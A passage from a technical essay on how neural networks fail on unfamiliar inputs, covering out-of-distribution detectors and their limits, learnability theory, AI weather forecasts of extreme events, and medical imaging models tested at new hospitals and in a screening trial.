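SmOOD's OOD label depends on the model's error, so the same design can be OOD for one model and not for another. SmOOD's recall is therefore the share of large errors it catches, whether or not the designs are unlike the training data.

The OOD designs in these studies were not very different from the training data. Bombardier's engineers chose all the designs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal steps and spreads the samples over them. The 2,259 training designs and the 1,960 test designs came from the same design space. Ben Braiek and colleagues describe the OOD designs as corner cases with extreme behaviour rather than a new distribution. A recall of 93% therefore doesn't show how many errors SmOOD would catch if, for example, engineers tried wings longer than any in the sample.

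The earlier climb-time network shows how it could fail there. The network predicted a steady 0.5 minutes per tonne even above 30 tonnes, where the true slope is much steeper. Its profile at 35 tonnes is identical to its profile at 25 tonnes (the "steady slope" column in the table), so no classifier given only the profile can flag one without flagging the other.

This may be a common problem far from the data. SmOOD's networks use ReLUs, so their output consists of a finite number of flat pieces. If an engineer keeps moving a design in one direction, the output eventually follows a straight line and the variance of the slope drops to zero. SmOOD could still flag such a design if the slope is unusually steep, but the erratic behaviour it relies on will be absent.

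SmOOD might also send correct predictions to the simulation. If the network had correctly learned the bend at 30 tonnes, its profile there would still match the "sudden bend" column, and SmOOD might flag the design, though this would only waste time. The engineers also suggested storing the flagged designs and retraining the network on them, since the simulation provides the right answers. This would extend the range of designs on which the network is reliable.

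### Confidence, distance and density

SmOOD needs validation errors to learn from, but most OOD detectors don't. They compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. These detectors differ mainly in which score they use.

A confidence score uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its labels. The detector accepts an input whose highest probability is 0.98 and may reject one whose highest is 0.45. A distance score uses the input's features, which are the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. The detector measures how far they lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how widely that class spreads in each direction. A density score comes from a separate generative model and can be high for images unlike any in the training data, as happened with the house-number pictures.

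Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input is unfamiliar. Low confidence means that the network's output does not clearly favour one of its labels, which can happen with a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes, and the networks were much less confident about these. A network can also be confident about an unfamiliar input, as the cat-and-dog network could be about an aeroplane. Confidence scores did no better than chance at detecting images of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class.

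In 2025 tests on 14 ImageNet networks, confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The scores did even worse with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, but the scores accepted at least 92% of the examples from two other datasets.

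Suppose such a detector receives 10,000 inputs in production, of which 1% are OOD, and it misses 60% of the OOD inputs. It flags 40 of the 100 OOD inputs, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only about 7% of its alarms are correct, and an operator who checks them all still never sees the other 60 OOD inputs. Raising the threshold would catch more of those 60 but also cause more false alarms.

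Distance scores can fail for a different reason. A network keeps the features that help it separate its training classes, and these may not include the ones that would reveal a new class. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. They measured detection by the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. The distance score's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

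Larger networks often contain useful features, but irrelevant ones obscure them. Keeping only the most helpful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, finding those directions required OOD images, and directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

A more accurate density model doesn't necessarily make a better detector either. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar inputs flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. If the developers instead centre their model very far to the left, the detector ranks larger inputs as more suspicious, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.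 The less accurate model gives better detection because the OOD inputs happen to lie to the right of the familiar ones, but the developers would have to know this in advance to choose that model.

### Attempts to improve the scores

Outlier exposure, a popular remedy, trains the network to give low confidence on a separate set of outlier images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes but lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes under changed conditions. Outlier exposure might therefore make a sign reader worse at reading signs in light snow.

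Another remedy is to give the network an extra label for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. This approach can work if developers know roughly what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, but in open traffic they usually don't.

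Some detectors train several networks, or estimate a range of plausible parameters for one, and treat disagreement among the predictions as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. But networks tend to agree more when they are trained on more familiar data, and they may then agree on unfamiliar inputs too. In an experiment with three classes, this kind of detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew.

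Larger networks detect unfamiliar inputs better, but the improvement with size is slow. A classifier trained on labelled examples from both ImageNet and a difficult set of new classes could not completely separate the two, even with features from the largest network tested, which had been trained on internet-scale data. Its AUROC stayed below 0.95. The best ordinary detector, which had no such examples, did worse.

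These results come mostly from single images of new classes, which are hard to detect. A lasting change in the whole scene can be much easier. In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) took a network that labels the parts of a street scene and added a second output that reconstructs the camera image from the network's internal features. They trained both outputs on 2,392 simulated images of driving at dawn. The reconstruction should be worse in conditions such as night, fog or winter, so its quality can serve as a score for detecting them.

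For single images, the scores at dawn overlapped with those in other conditions. Averaging the scores over 50 consecutive images separated the two groups completely. Collecting 50 images at five a second takes ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. Averaging would also hide a brief anomaly, because a strange object in one image hardly changes the average of 50.

Even with this separation, the score was a poor guide to the network's accuracy. The network was much less accurate outside dawn, as expected, but among the images from other conditions, it was slightly less accurate on those with better reconstructions. An operator can use a monitor like this to detect that conditions have changed, but needs another way to find out how much the change matters.

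### Detecting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector and found that it still missed some of the network's errors. They conclude that a monitor should aim to detect the network's errors, because errors cause the harm, and they propose judging every monitor by the share of errors it catches. Developers can compute this share whenever they have labelled test data.

Which monitor looks best depends on whether monitors are judged by the errors they catch or by the OOD images they catch. One study compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset. One of the monitors, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images in each class and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out for the number of OOD images it caught. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD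 results could have passed over it.

Developers normally draw the boxes around all the training images, including the few that the network misclassifies. The misclassified images tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Leaving them out is easy and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, a small but consistent gain, with precision unchanged at 68%. The simple version of the monitor still missed almost a quarter of the errors, and about a third of the predictions it rejected were correct.

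*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) presents SelfChecker, a tool for detecting a network's errors directly. Its developers had found confidence to be a poor warning sign, because 75% of the wrong predictions from one CIFAR-10 network had a confidence above 70%. They based the tool instead on the observation that a network sometimes reaches the right label in an intermediate layer and then changes it to a wrong one.

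SelfChecker estimates how the features of the training images are distributed for each class in each layer of the network. For a new image, it finds the class that best matches the features in each layer. If most of a selected group of layers match a different class from the network's final prediction, it raises an alarm and can suggest another label. In tests on four image datasets, it flagged 60.56% of the wrong predictions and only 2.04% of the correct ones.

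If a network with these rates is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, SelfChecker would flag about 61 of the 100 errors and 18 of the 900 correct answers. Of the 921 predictions it accepts, 39 would be wrong, so a check that takes about 35 milliseconds would cut the error rate substantially, from 10% to about 4%.

However, SelfChecker assumes that production inputs come from a distribution similar to the training data. If they don't, both rates could change, and developers would need labelled examples from the new conditions to measure them. The same applies to SmOOD. Guérin and colleagues are right that errors are the better target when labels are available, but measuring a monitor this way doesn't establish how many errors it will catch in conditions nobody has sampled.

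An OOD detector may have an advantage in those conditions because it can reject an input merely for being unfamiliar, before anyone has established whether the network handles such inputs well. If the system has a good fallback, losing some correct answers may be acceptable. But the detector must recognise unfamiliar inputs of any kind, and there are theoretical limits to how far it can do this.

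### When unfamiliarity can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any training method can produce a good detector from familiar data alone. They extend a conference paper from 2022. In their setting, the familiar inputs belong to known classes and the OOD inputs belong to new ones. A method $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ familiar, labelled examples and returns a detector $A(S)$, which either assigns a known class or reports that the input is OOD. Detection is learnable if some method satisfies

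$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S))-\inf_{h}R(h)\big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss from a detector's mistakes on a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs, and $\inf_h R(h)$ is the lowest loss that any detector under consideration could achieve. Given enough examples, the method must produce a detector whose expected loss is arbitrarily close to that lowest loss, for every combination of familiar and OOD distributions that the developer wants to allow for.

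Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the developer allows for every combination, because familiar and OOD inputs may overlap. For example, suppose a detector measures only the height of a sign in a photograph, and familiar signs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A new kind of sign appears only within one tenth of that range, but nobody knows which tenth.

If the developers knew which tenth contained the new signs, they could reject every sign in it. They would then catch all the new signs and wrongly reject 10% of the familiar ones. Suppose they don't know, and their detector rejects three of the tenths. It wrongly rejects 30% of the familiar signs and, averaged over the ten possibilities, misses 70% of the new ones. However many tenths it rejects, the two rates add up to 100%, just as they would if it rejected signs at random. More photographs of familiar signs would not help,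 because the developers already know exactly how familiar signs are distributed.

Fang and colleagues also proved that OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. For detectors built from fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, detection is learnable across all such cases if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even at the size of MNIST's small digits there are $256^{784}$ possible images. The theorem guarantees success only as the training data grow without limit, so it offers little practical assurance when there are so many possible inputs.

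These results rule out a detector that works for everything, and the researchers say that developers should design different detectors for different situations. They also prove that detection is learnable in some narrower cases. According to their theory, it is learnable for images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones, which fits the success of many detectors on easy benchmarks. Detection is hard when a new class looks much like a known one, such as dogs for a network trained on cats.

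In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A uniform guarantee requires one amount of training data to be enough for every case the developer allows for, while a non-uniform guarantee lets the amount vary from case to case. They show that several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform guarantee, and they give methods that achieve it. However, a developer may not know which case she faces, and so may not know whether she has collected enough data.

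### Learners that can refuse

The strongest positive results come from methods that also receive unlabelled inputs from production and may decline to answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes one such approach, PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020. It produces a classifier and a region of inputs on which the classifier will answer. The classifier must make few errors on the production inputs inside the region, and the region must contain nearly all inputs of the kind seen in training.

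Klivans and colleagues propose a method that either returns a classifier or rejects the whole production distribution, instead of deciding separately for each input. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$. Any classifier it returns must be wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of production inputs. If the production inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must not reject them. Without the second condition, a method could satisfy the first by rejecting everything.

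A simple case shows how such guarantees can extend to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two measurements determine whether ice will form on a wing, and the correct rule is a straight line through the origin, with ice on one side and no ice on the other. The training data fix the line's angle to within 1 degree either way. All the lines consistent with the data give the same answer except in a narrow wedge on each side of the origin.

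The classifier must be right on every input outside the wedges, even one a thousand times further from the origin than any training example. A learner that decides input by input can therefore answer outside the wedges and refuse inside them. A learner that accepts or rejects the whole distribution can measure the fraction of production inputs that fall in the wedges. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, that fraction is about 1.1%, and the classifier's error rate is at most that. If the fraction is 30% in a large sample, the learner rejects the distribution.

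This guarantee covers unfamiliar inputs without any labels for them, which none of the detectors described so far can offer. It also assumes nothing about how the production inputs are distributed, but it does assume that the correct rule is a straight line everywhere, including far beyond the training data. If the real boundary curves at low temperatures that nobody sampled, the learner can be confidently wrong there, much as the climb-time network was wrong about heavy aircraft.

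Klivans and colleagues' method makes similar but more general assumptions. The correct answers must follow, at least approximately, a rule of a stated type, such as a flat boundary, a combination of several flat boundaries or a decision tree. The training inputs must also follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For many of these rules, the method compares averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the training and production inputs, and rejects the production inputs if any differ too much. This avoids the intractable distance calculation in the earlier bound on production error. The rules covered in the 2023 paper do not include deep networks like those that read road signs.

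The method may also reject production inputs that the classifier would have handled well. The second condition protects only distributions identical to the training distribution, so a harmless shift can trigger a rejection. The guarantee doesn't specify how often this happens, which matters to an operator who expects some shift every winter.

Fang and colleagues treat a training method as any mapping from data to a detector, with no limit on its running time, so a faster algorithm cannot get around their impossibility theorems. Klivans and colleagues prove a limit on speed. For two broad types of rule, including those whose boundary encloses a convex shape, any method of the kind they study needs time that grows exponentially with the number of input variables $d$. Ordinary learning without a shift can be done in time that grows roughly exponentially in $\sqrt{d}$.

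The difficulty of PQ learning is partly conjecture. PQ learning is equivalent to another learning problem that researchers believe is slow to solve even for simple rules, because a fast solution would also give a fast way to learn any rule of the form "one of these lists of conditions holds". No fast way to learn such rules is known, but finding one would remove this reason to think PQ learning is hard.

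Faster algorithms would not help with a change in the correct answers themselves. In the spam example, a method that checks only the messages would find no difference between the users, and the second condition would oblige it to accept. When no single rule fits both sets of labels, the guarantee weakens to

$$\text{error}\le O(\lambda)+\varepsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is the joint error from the earlier bound. In the spam example it is at least 30%, so the guarantee permits the filter to misclassify every newsletter. Klivans and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$.

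## How tested networks performed under new conditions

Weather forecasting is a good test of how neural networks handle unfamiliar inputs because forecasts can be checked within days. Traditional forecasting programs solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, while neural networks learn from past weather. A network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. Most of these networks are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. On average, they now often forecast better than the best physics-based models.

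### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a network can learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little compute to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version of the model, they removed from the training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly those in Categories 3 to 5.

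Removing the strong cyclones cut the training data by a quarter. To check that a general shortage of data wasn't hurting the network's performance, the team trained another version that left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong cyclones. Two more versions each left out the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. The team trained five copies of each version, 25 networks in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with a central pressure below 970 hPa.

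| Training data | Accuracy on global weather | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Normal | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | Similar | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Similar | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one basin | Similar | In that basin, many storms fall well below 970 hPa |

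Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the first two versions had Lee reaching Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, then slowly recovering to about Category 3. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was wrong. When the team started this version from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

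The ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, because cyclones cover so little of the globe. They occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026). If a network's errors doubled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its root-mean-square error would rise by only about 0.7%. The test years did contain Category 5 storms, but the ordinary scores averaged the errors there with those from the rest of the globe.

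A test based on physics would not have picked out the bad version either. Some distance above the surface, the wind around a cyclone approximately satisfies

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is gravity and $f$ reflects the Earth's rotation. The inward force from the pressure difference balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces. ERA5's Category 5 cyclones satisfy this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the network trained on all the data and the one trained without strong cyclones violated it by about the same amount. An engineer running this test would have found a real fault in both networks, but could not have told from it which one would miss a Category 5 storm.

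The experiment covers one network design and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but retraining the larger ones repeatedly would cost far more.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, kept the training data unchanged and collected events that went beyond them. They looked for places where the temperature or wind in 2020 broke the local 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind, many of them neighbouring points in the same event.

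Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all the data for 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors. On record-breaking events alone, HRES did better at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few of these events, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

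Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison is unfair. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so the single forecast each one gives is an estimate of the average outcome, whereas HRES gives one physically possible outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that tomorrow reaches a record 40 °C and an 80% chance that it reaches 32 °C. A network trained this way would forecast the average, 33.6 °C, rather than a record, even if it had learned the probabilities exactly.

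This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. A run drawn at random from the same two outcomes would forecast 40 °C on only a fifth of the days that reached 40 °C. Across all the days that reached 40 °C, it would be too low by 6.4 °C on average, the same as the network, and its root-mean-square error would be larger, at about 7.2 °C. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It might have had better information about record days, or it might simply forecast higher temperatures in general.

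A better comparison uses models that each produce an ensemble, a set of many possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on temperatures over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For the AI ensembles, the share was between 9% and 21%.

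In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than in any of the physics ensemble's forecasts from 36 and 12 hours before, but the AI models assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

A standard statistical adjustment, fitted to the physics ensemble's past errors, cut its share of missed records to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than those of the AI models. Wessel and colleagues say the AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but that any such trouble does not currently make their probabilities for record heat worse than those of the physics ensemble. The study covered one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly and is therefore easier to forecast than hurricane winds or torrential rain.

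### When the reference is partly a simulation

The comparison also depends on which weather dataset serves as the test oracle. ERA5 and the European Centre's operational analysis both reconstruct the weather from observations and a physics-based model, but in 2022 they often disagreed about where records were broken. ERA5 had 622,799 cases of record heat over land and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI models clearly won when judged by the operational analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them, but won on some measures and lost on others when judged by ERA5.

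The team then checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. The AI models' Brier scores for records were again better than the physics ensemble's, this time by 7% to 19%. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. When measured against the operational analysis, only 9% to 21% of records were missed this way. Some of the difference probably arises because a forecast covers a whole grid square and a thermometer measures one spot, but the higher figure is the relevant one for someone at that spot.

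Chalumeau and colleagues note that the ERA5 reconstruction underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network can score well against ERA5 by making the same mistake. They tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, the best ensemble, Google DeepMind's FGN, forecast the storm's position better than the physics ensemble did. But they also found that FGN's peak winds were too weak for much of the forecast, even compared with the operational analysis.

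Developers had trained this model on ERA5 and then fine-tuned it on the operational analysis, in which cyclones are stronger. After fine-tuning, its storms were still similar in strength to those in ERA5. A large pretraining dataset can therefore leave a bias that later training on better data does not remove.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to the ERA5 reanalysis, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km across. The highest value for that area in the training data of three leading AI weather models was 33 mm. Five days ahead, two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm. The third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

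Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, consider whether the models extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally heavy rain in other places, which the team calls translocation. Translocation looks more likely, because the training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more, and the team found no evidence of extrapolation. Retraining the models without those storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would test this directly but was too expensive. The team relied instead on fine-tuning experiments and measurements of which parts of the globe influence a model's forecast for Dubai.

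The cyclone experiment is also consistent with translocation, since networks trained without one ocean's strong cyclones could still forecast some of them after training on strong cyclones from another. Broad training data can apparently help a network forecast events that have no local precedent. But FuXi learned from nearly the same data as the other two models and still forecast too little rain, so relevant examples in the training data are not enough to ensure an accurate forecast.

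Broad training data also makes it harder to say which inputs are out-of-distribution. Judged by local records, the Dubai storm was far outside the training data, yet two models handled it. In the cyclone experiment, the researchers removed the strong tropical cyclones from the training data, but plenty of pressures below 988 hPa remained, because storms outside the tropics often get that low. A check on the global range of pressures would therefore have classified a Category 5 cyclone as in-distribution. The network still failed, because storms outside the tropics work differently and have a different relation between wind and pressure.

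The Dubai storm also carried more moisture northwards near the city than at any time in the local training data. The southerly wind and the humidity were each high but not unprecedented, so a check on single measurements would miss that their combination was new. The same problem arises when testers cover every condition separately but leave out a combination of them.

### Hurricane forecasts in use

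An AI model has become the most accurate source of forecasts for where hurricanes will go, even though the cyclone experiment might suggest that such models are a poor choice for forecasting them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025. To address the weak winds in reconstructed weather, its developers also trained it on expert records of the position, strength and size of nearly 5,000 real cyclones. These records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes of general weather data.

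Researchers tested the model on cyclones from 2023 to 2025. For each test year, they retrained it on data through the end of the previous year, so every test storm occurred after the training period. For 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European physics ensemble. The error in its three-day wind speed forecasts was 3.75 knots smaller than that of a specialised American hurricane model.

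Rapid intensification, in which winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day, remains difficult to forecast. Forecasters measure success by dividing correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. The model raised this score from just under 0.3 to 0.5, but there was still one miss or false alarm for every correct warning.

DeepMind's model has also performed well in live use. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a week before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica with winds of 185 miles per hour, forecast models gave different paths for the storm, and DeepMind's model correctly predicted its path and Category 5 strength. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's track forecasts up to 6 September 2026 were more accurate than those of every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the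 eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones, and a method that combines several models was the most accurate.

These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues removed the strongest storms from the training data, whereas DeepMind added thousands of detailed storm records, including some of strong storms. Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic storms on record, but DeepMind's model was trained on cyclones from every ocean, so it had other very strong storms to learn from. To find out whether it could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, researchers would have to repeat the removal experiment with it.

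A model that forecasts a storm's track well may still forecast its strength badly. In the 2025 season, the European Centre's AI model forecast tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but Local 10 describes its strength forecasts as worse than the historical average. In August 2026, the Centre introduced a correction that cut this error by a factor of three on 2025 storms. It is unclear from the published account whether the developers' tests missed the weakness or the developers knew about it before the 2025 season and accepted it.

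Good average track forecasts can also hide a weakness on rare storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse than them on storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use DeepMind's model alongside others, which gives them some protection against failures like these. Alet and colleagues found that the DeepMind model's errors are no more closely related to those of physics-based models than those models' errors are to each other, and often less so. Adding DeepMind's model to the Center's usual combinations of models reduced track errors by 28% on average and errors in predicted storm strength by 6%.

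### A network that recognised the hospital

In medicine, new conditions often mean a different hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They also tested the networks on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

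| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network that Zech and colleagues trained on X-rays from two hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from both, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital separately. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, so it did no worse there than at the hospitals it was trained on. People often quote this study for the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, but the 0.931 is misleading because it is higher than the network's score at either training hospital.

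The score on the mixture was so high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other X-rays. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the mixture. Networks can easily learn such a rule. The team trained one to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital.

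Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting X-rays to control how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the mixture. When the rates differed about tenfold, its score rose on the mixture but not in Indiana.

The team could have discovered this shortcut without data from a third hospital by scoring each training hospital separately. The held-out test missed the fault even though it had sampled the conditions where the fault occurred. Other differences in performance reflected real changes in conditions. For instance, the score of the network trained only on Mount Sinai's X-rays dropped from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. The Indiana results are the least certain, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

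### More recent evidence from several sites

Newer medical networks have also lost accuracy at new sites, sometimes in ways that aren't visible in the overall score. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, describes a network that detects pancreatic cancer. Its AUROC was 0.997 and 0.999 on two test sets from Taiwan and still high, at 0.920, on American patients, but its detection rate for tumours smaller than 2 cm dropped from 92.1% to 63.1%. It isn't clear from these figures alone whether the patients, the scanners or something else caused the drop.

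An experimental network in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* recognised every case of diabetic eye disease in its own test set, but none of the 457 cases in images from another public collection. For those cases, it never put the probability of the disease above 0.17. Its training images mostly showed advanced disease with obvious damage, and the new ones also had a different colour cast. Correcting the colours restored some of the lost accuracy.

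A developer would have needed different tests to detect the two causes. She could have found the colour problem with an invariance test that changed the colours of the original images. She could not have found the problem with milder disease by altering those images, because altering a picture of severe damage does not produce a realistic picture of early damage.

The performance of software that hospitals already use also varies between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated a program that hundreds of American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, the program's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it raised many false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital test the program on its own patients. The program may not be a neural network,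 but a hospital that buys one also can't tell from the vendor's average where in such a range its own results will fall.

Few developers publish tests of their systems under new conditions. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 research review, found that only 5.5% of its main set of records reported validation at outside or multiple sites, so most of these systems are not known to have been tested at a new hospital. Only 5.8% of the records reported a randomised trial.

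### A trial in use

A randomised trial avoids much of this uncertainty by measuring what happens when people use the system on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

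| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main purpose was to check that the AI system did not increase interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that missed them or took place before they were visible. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal without showing that the AI system reduces interval cancers. The increase in cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

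This trial is much stronger evidence than a held-out score. The mammograms came from women who attended screening, so they were drawn from the operational profile, and the researchers followed the women long enough to learn about cancers that both the AI system and the radiologists had missed. Nobody had to list in advance the unusual mammograms that might confuse the network, because any that turned up during the trial counted in the results in proportion to how often they occurred.

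However, the trial measured the network and the radiologists together. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, who may have caught some of the network's errors. The results therefore don't give the network's own failure rate or support using it without a radiologist.

The trial's results also come from Swedish screening at the time and from one version of the software. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies that version as Transpara 1.7.0. The benefit was consistent across ages and breast densities, which is some reason to expect it in populations with a different mix of the two. But a clinic whose mammography machines produce images unlike any in the trial would be using the network under conditions the trial did not cover.

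## The risks that remain and how engineers bound them

Anyone who releases a neural network accepts some residual risk, the risk that remains after testing, monitoring and restrictions on use. Engineers can bound this risk with a risk budget, which adds up the failures they must allow for and attributes each share to a cause.

### A budget for failures

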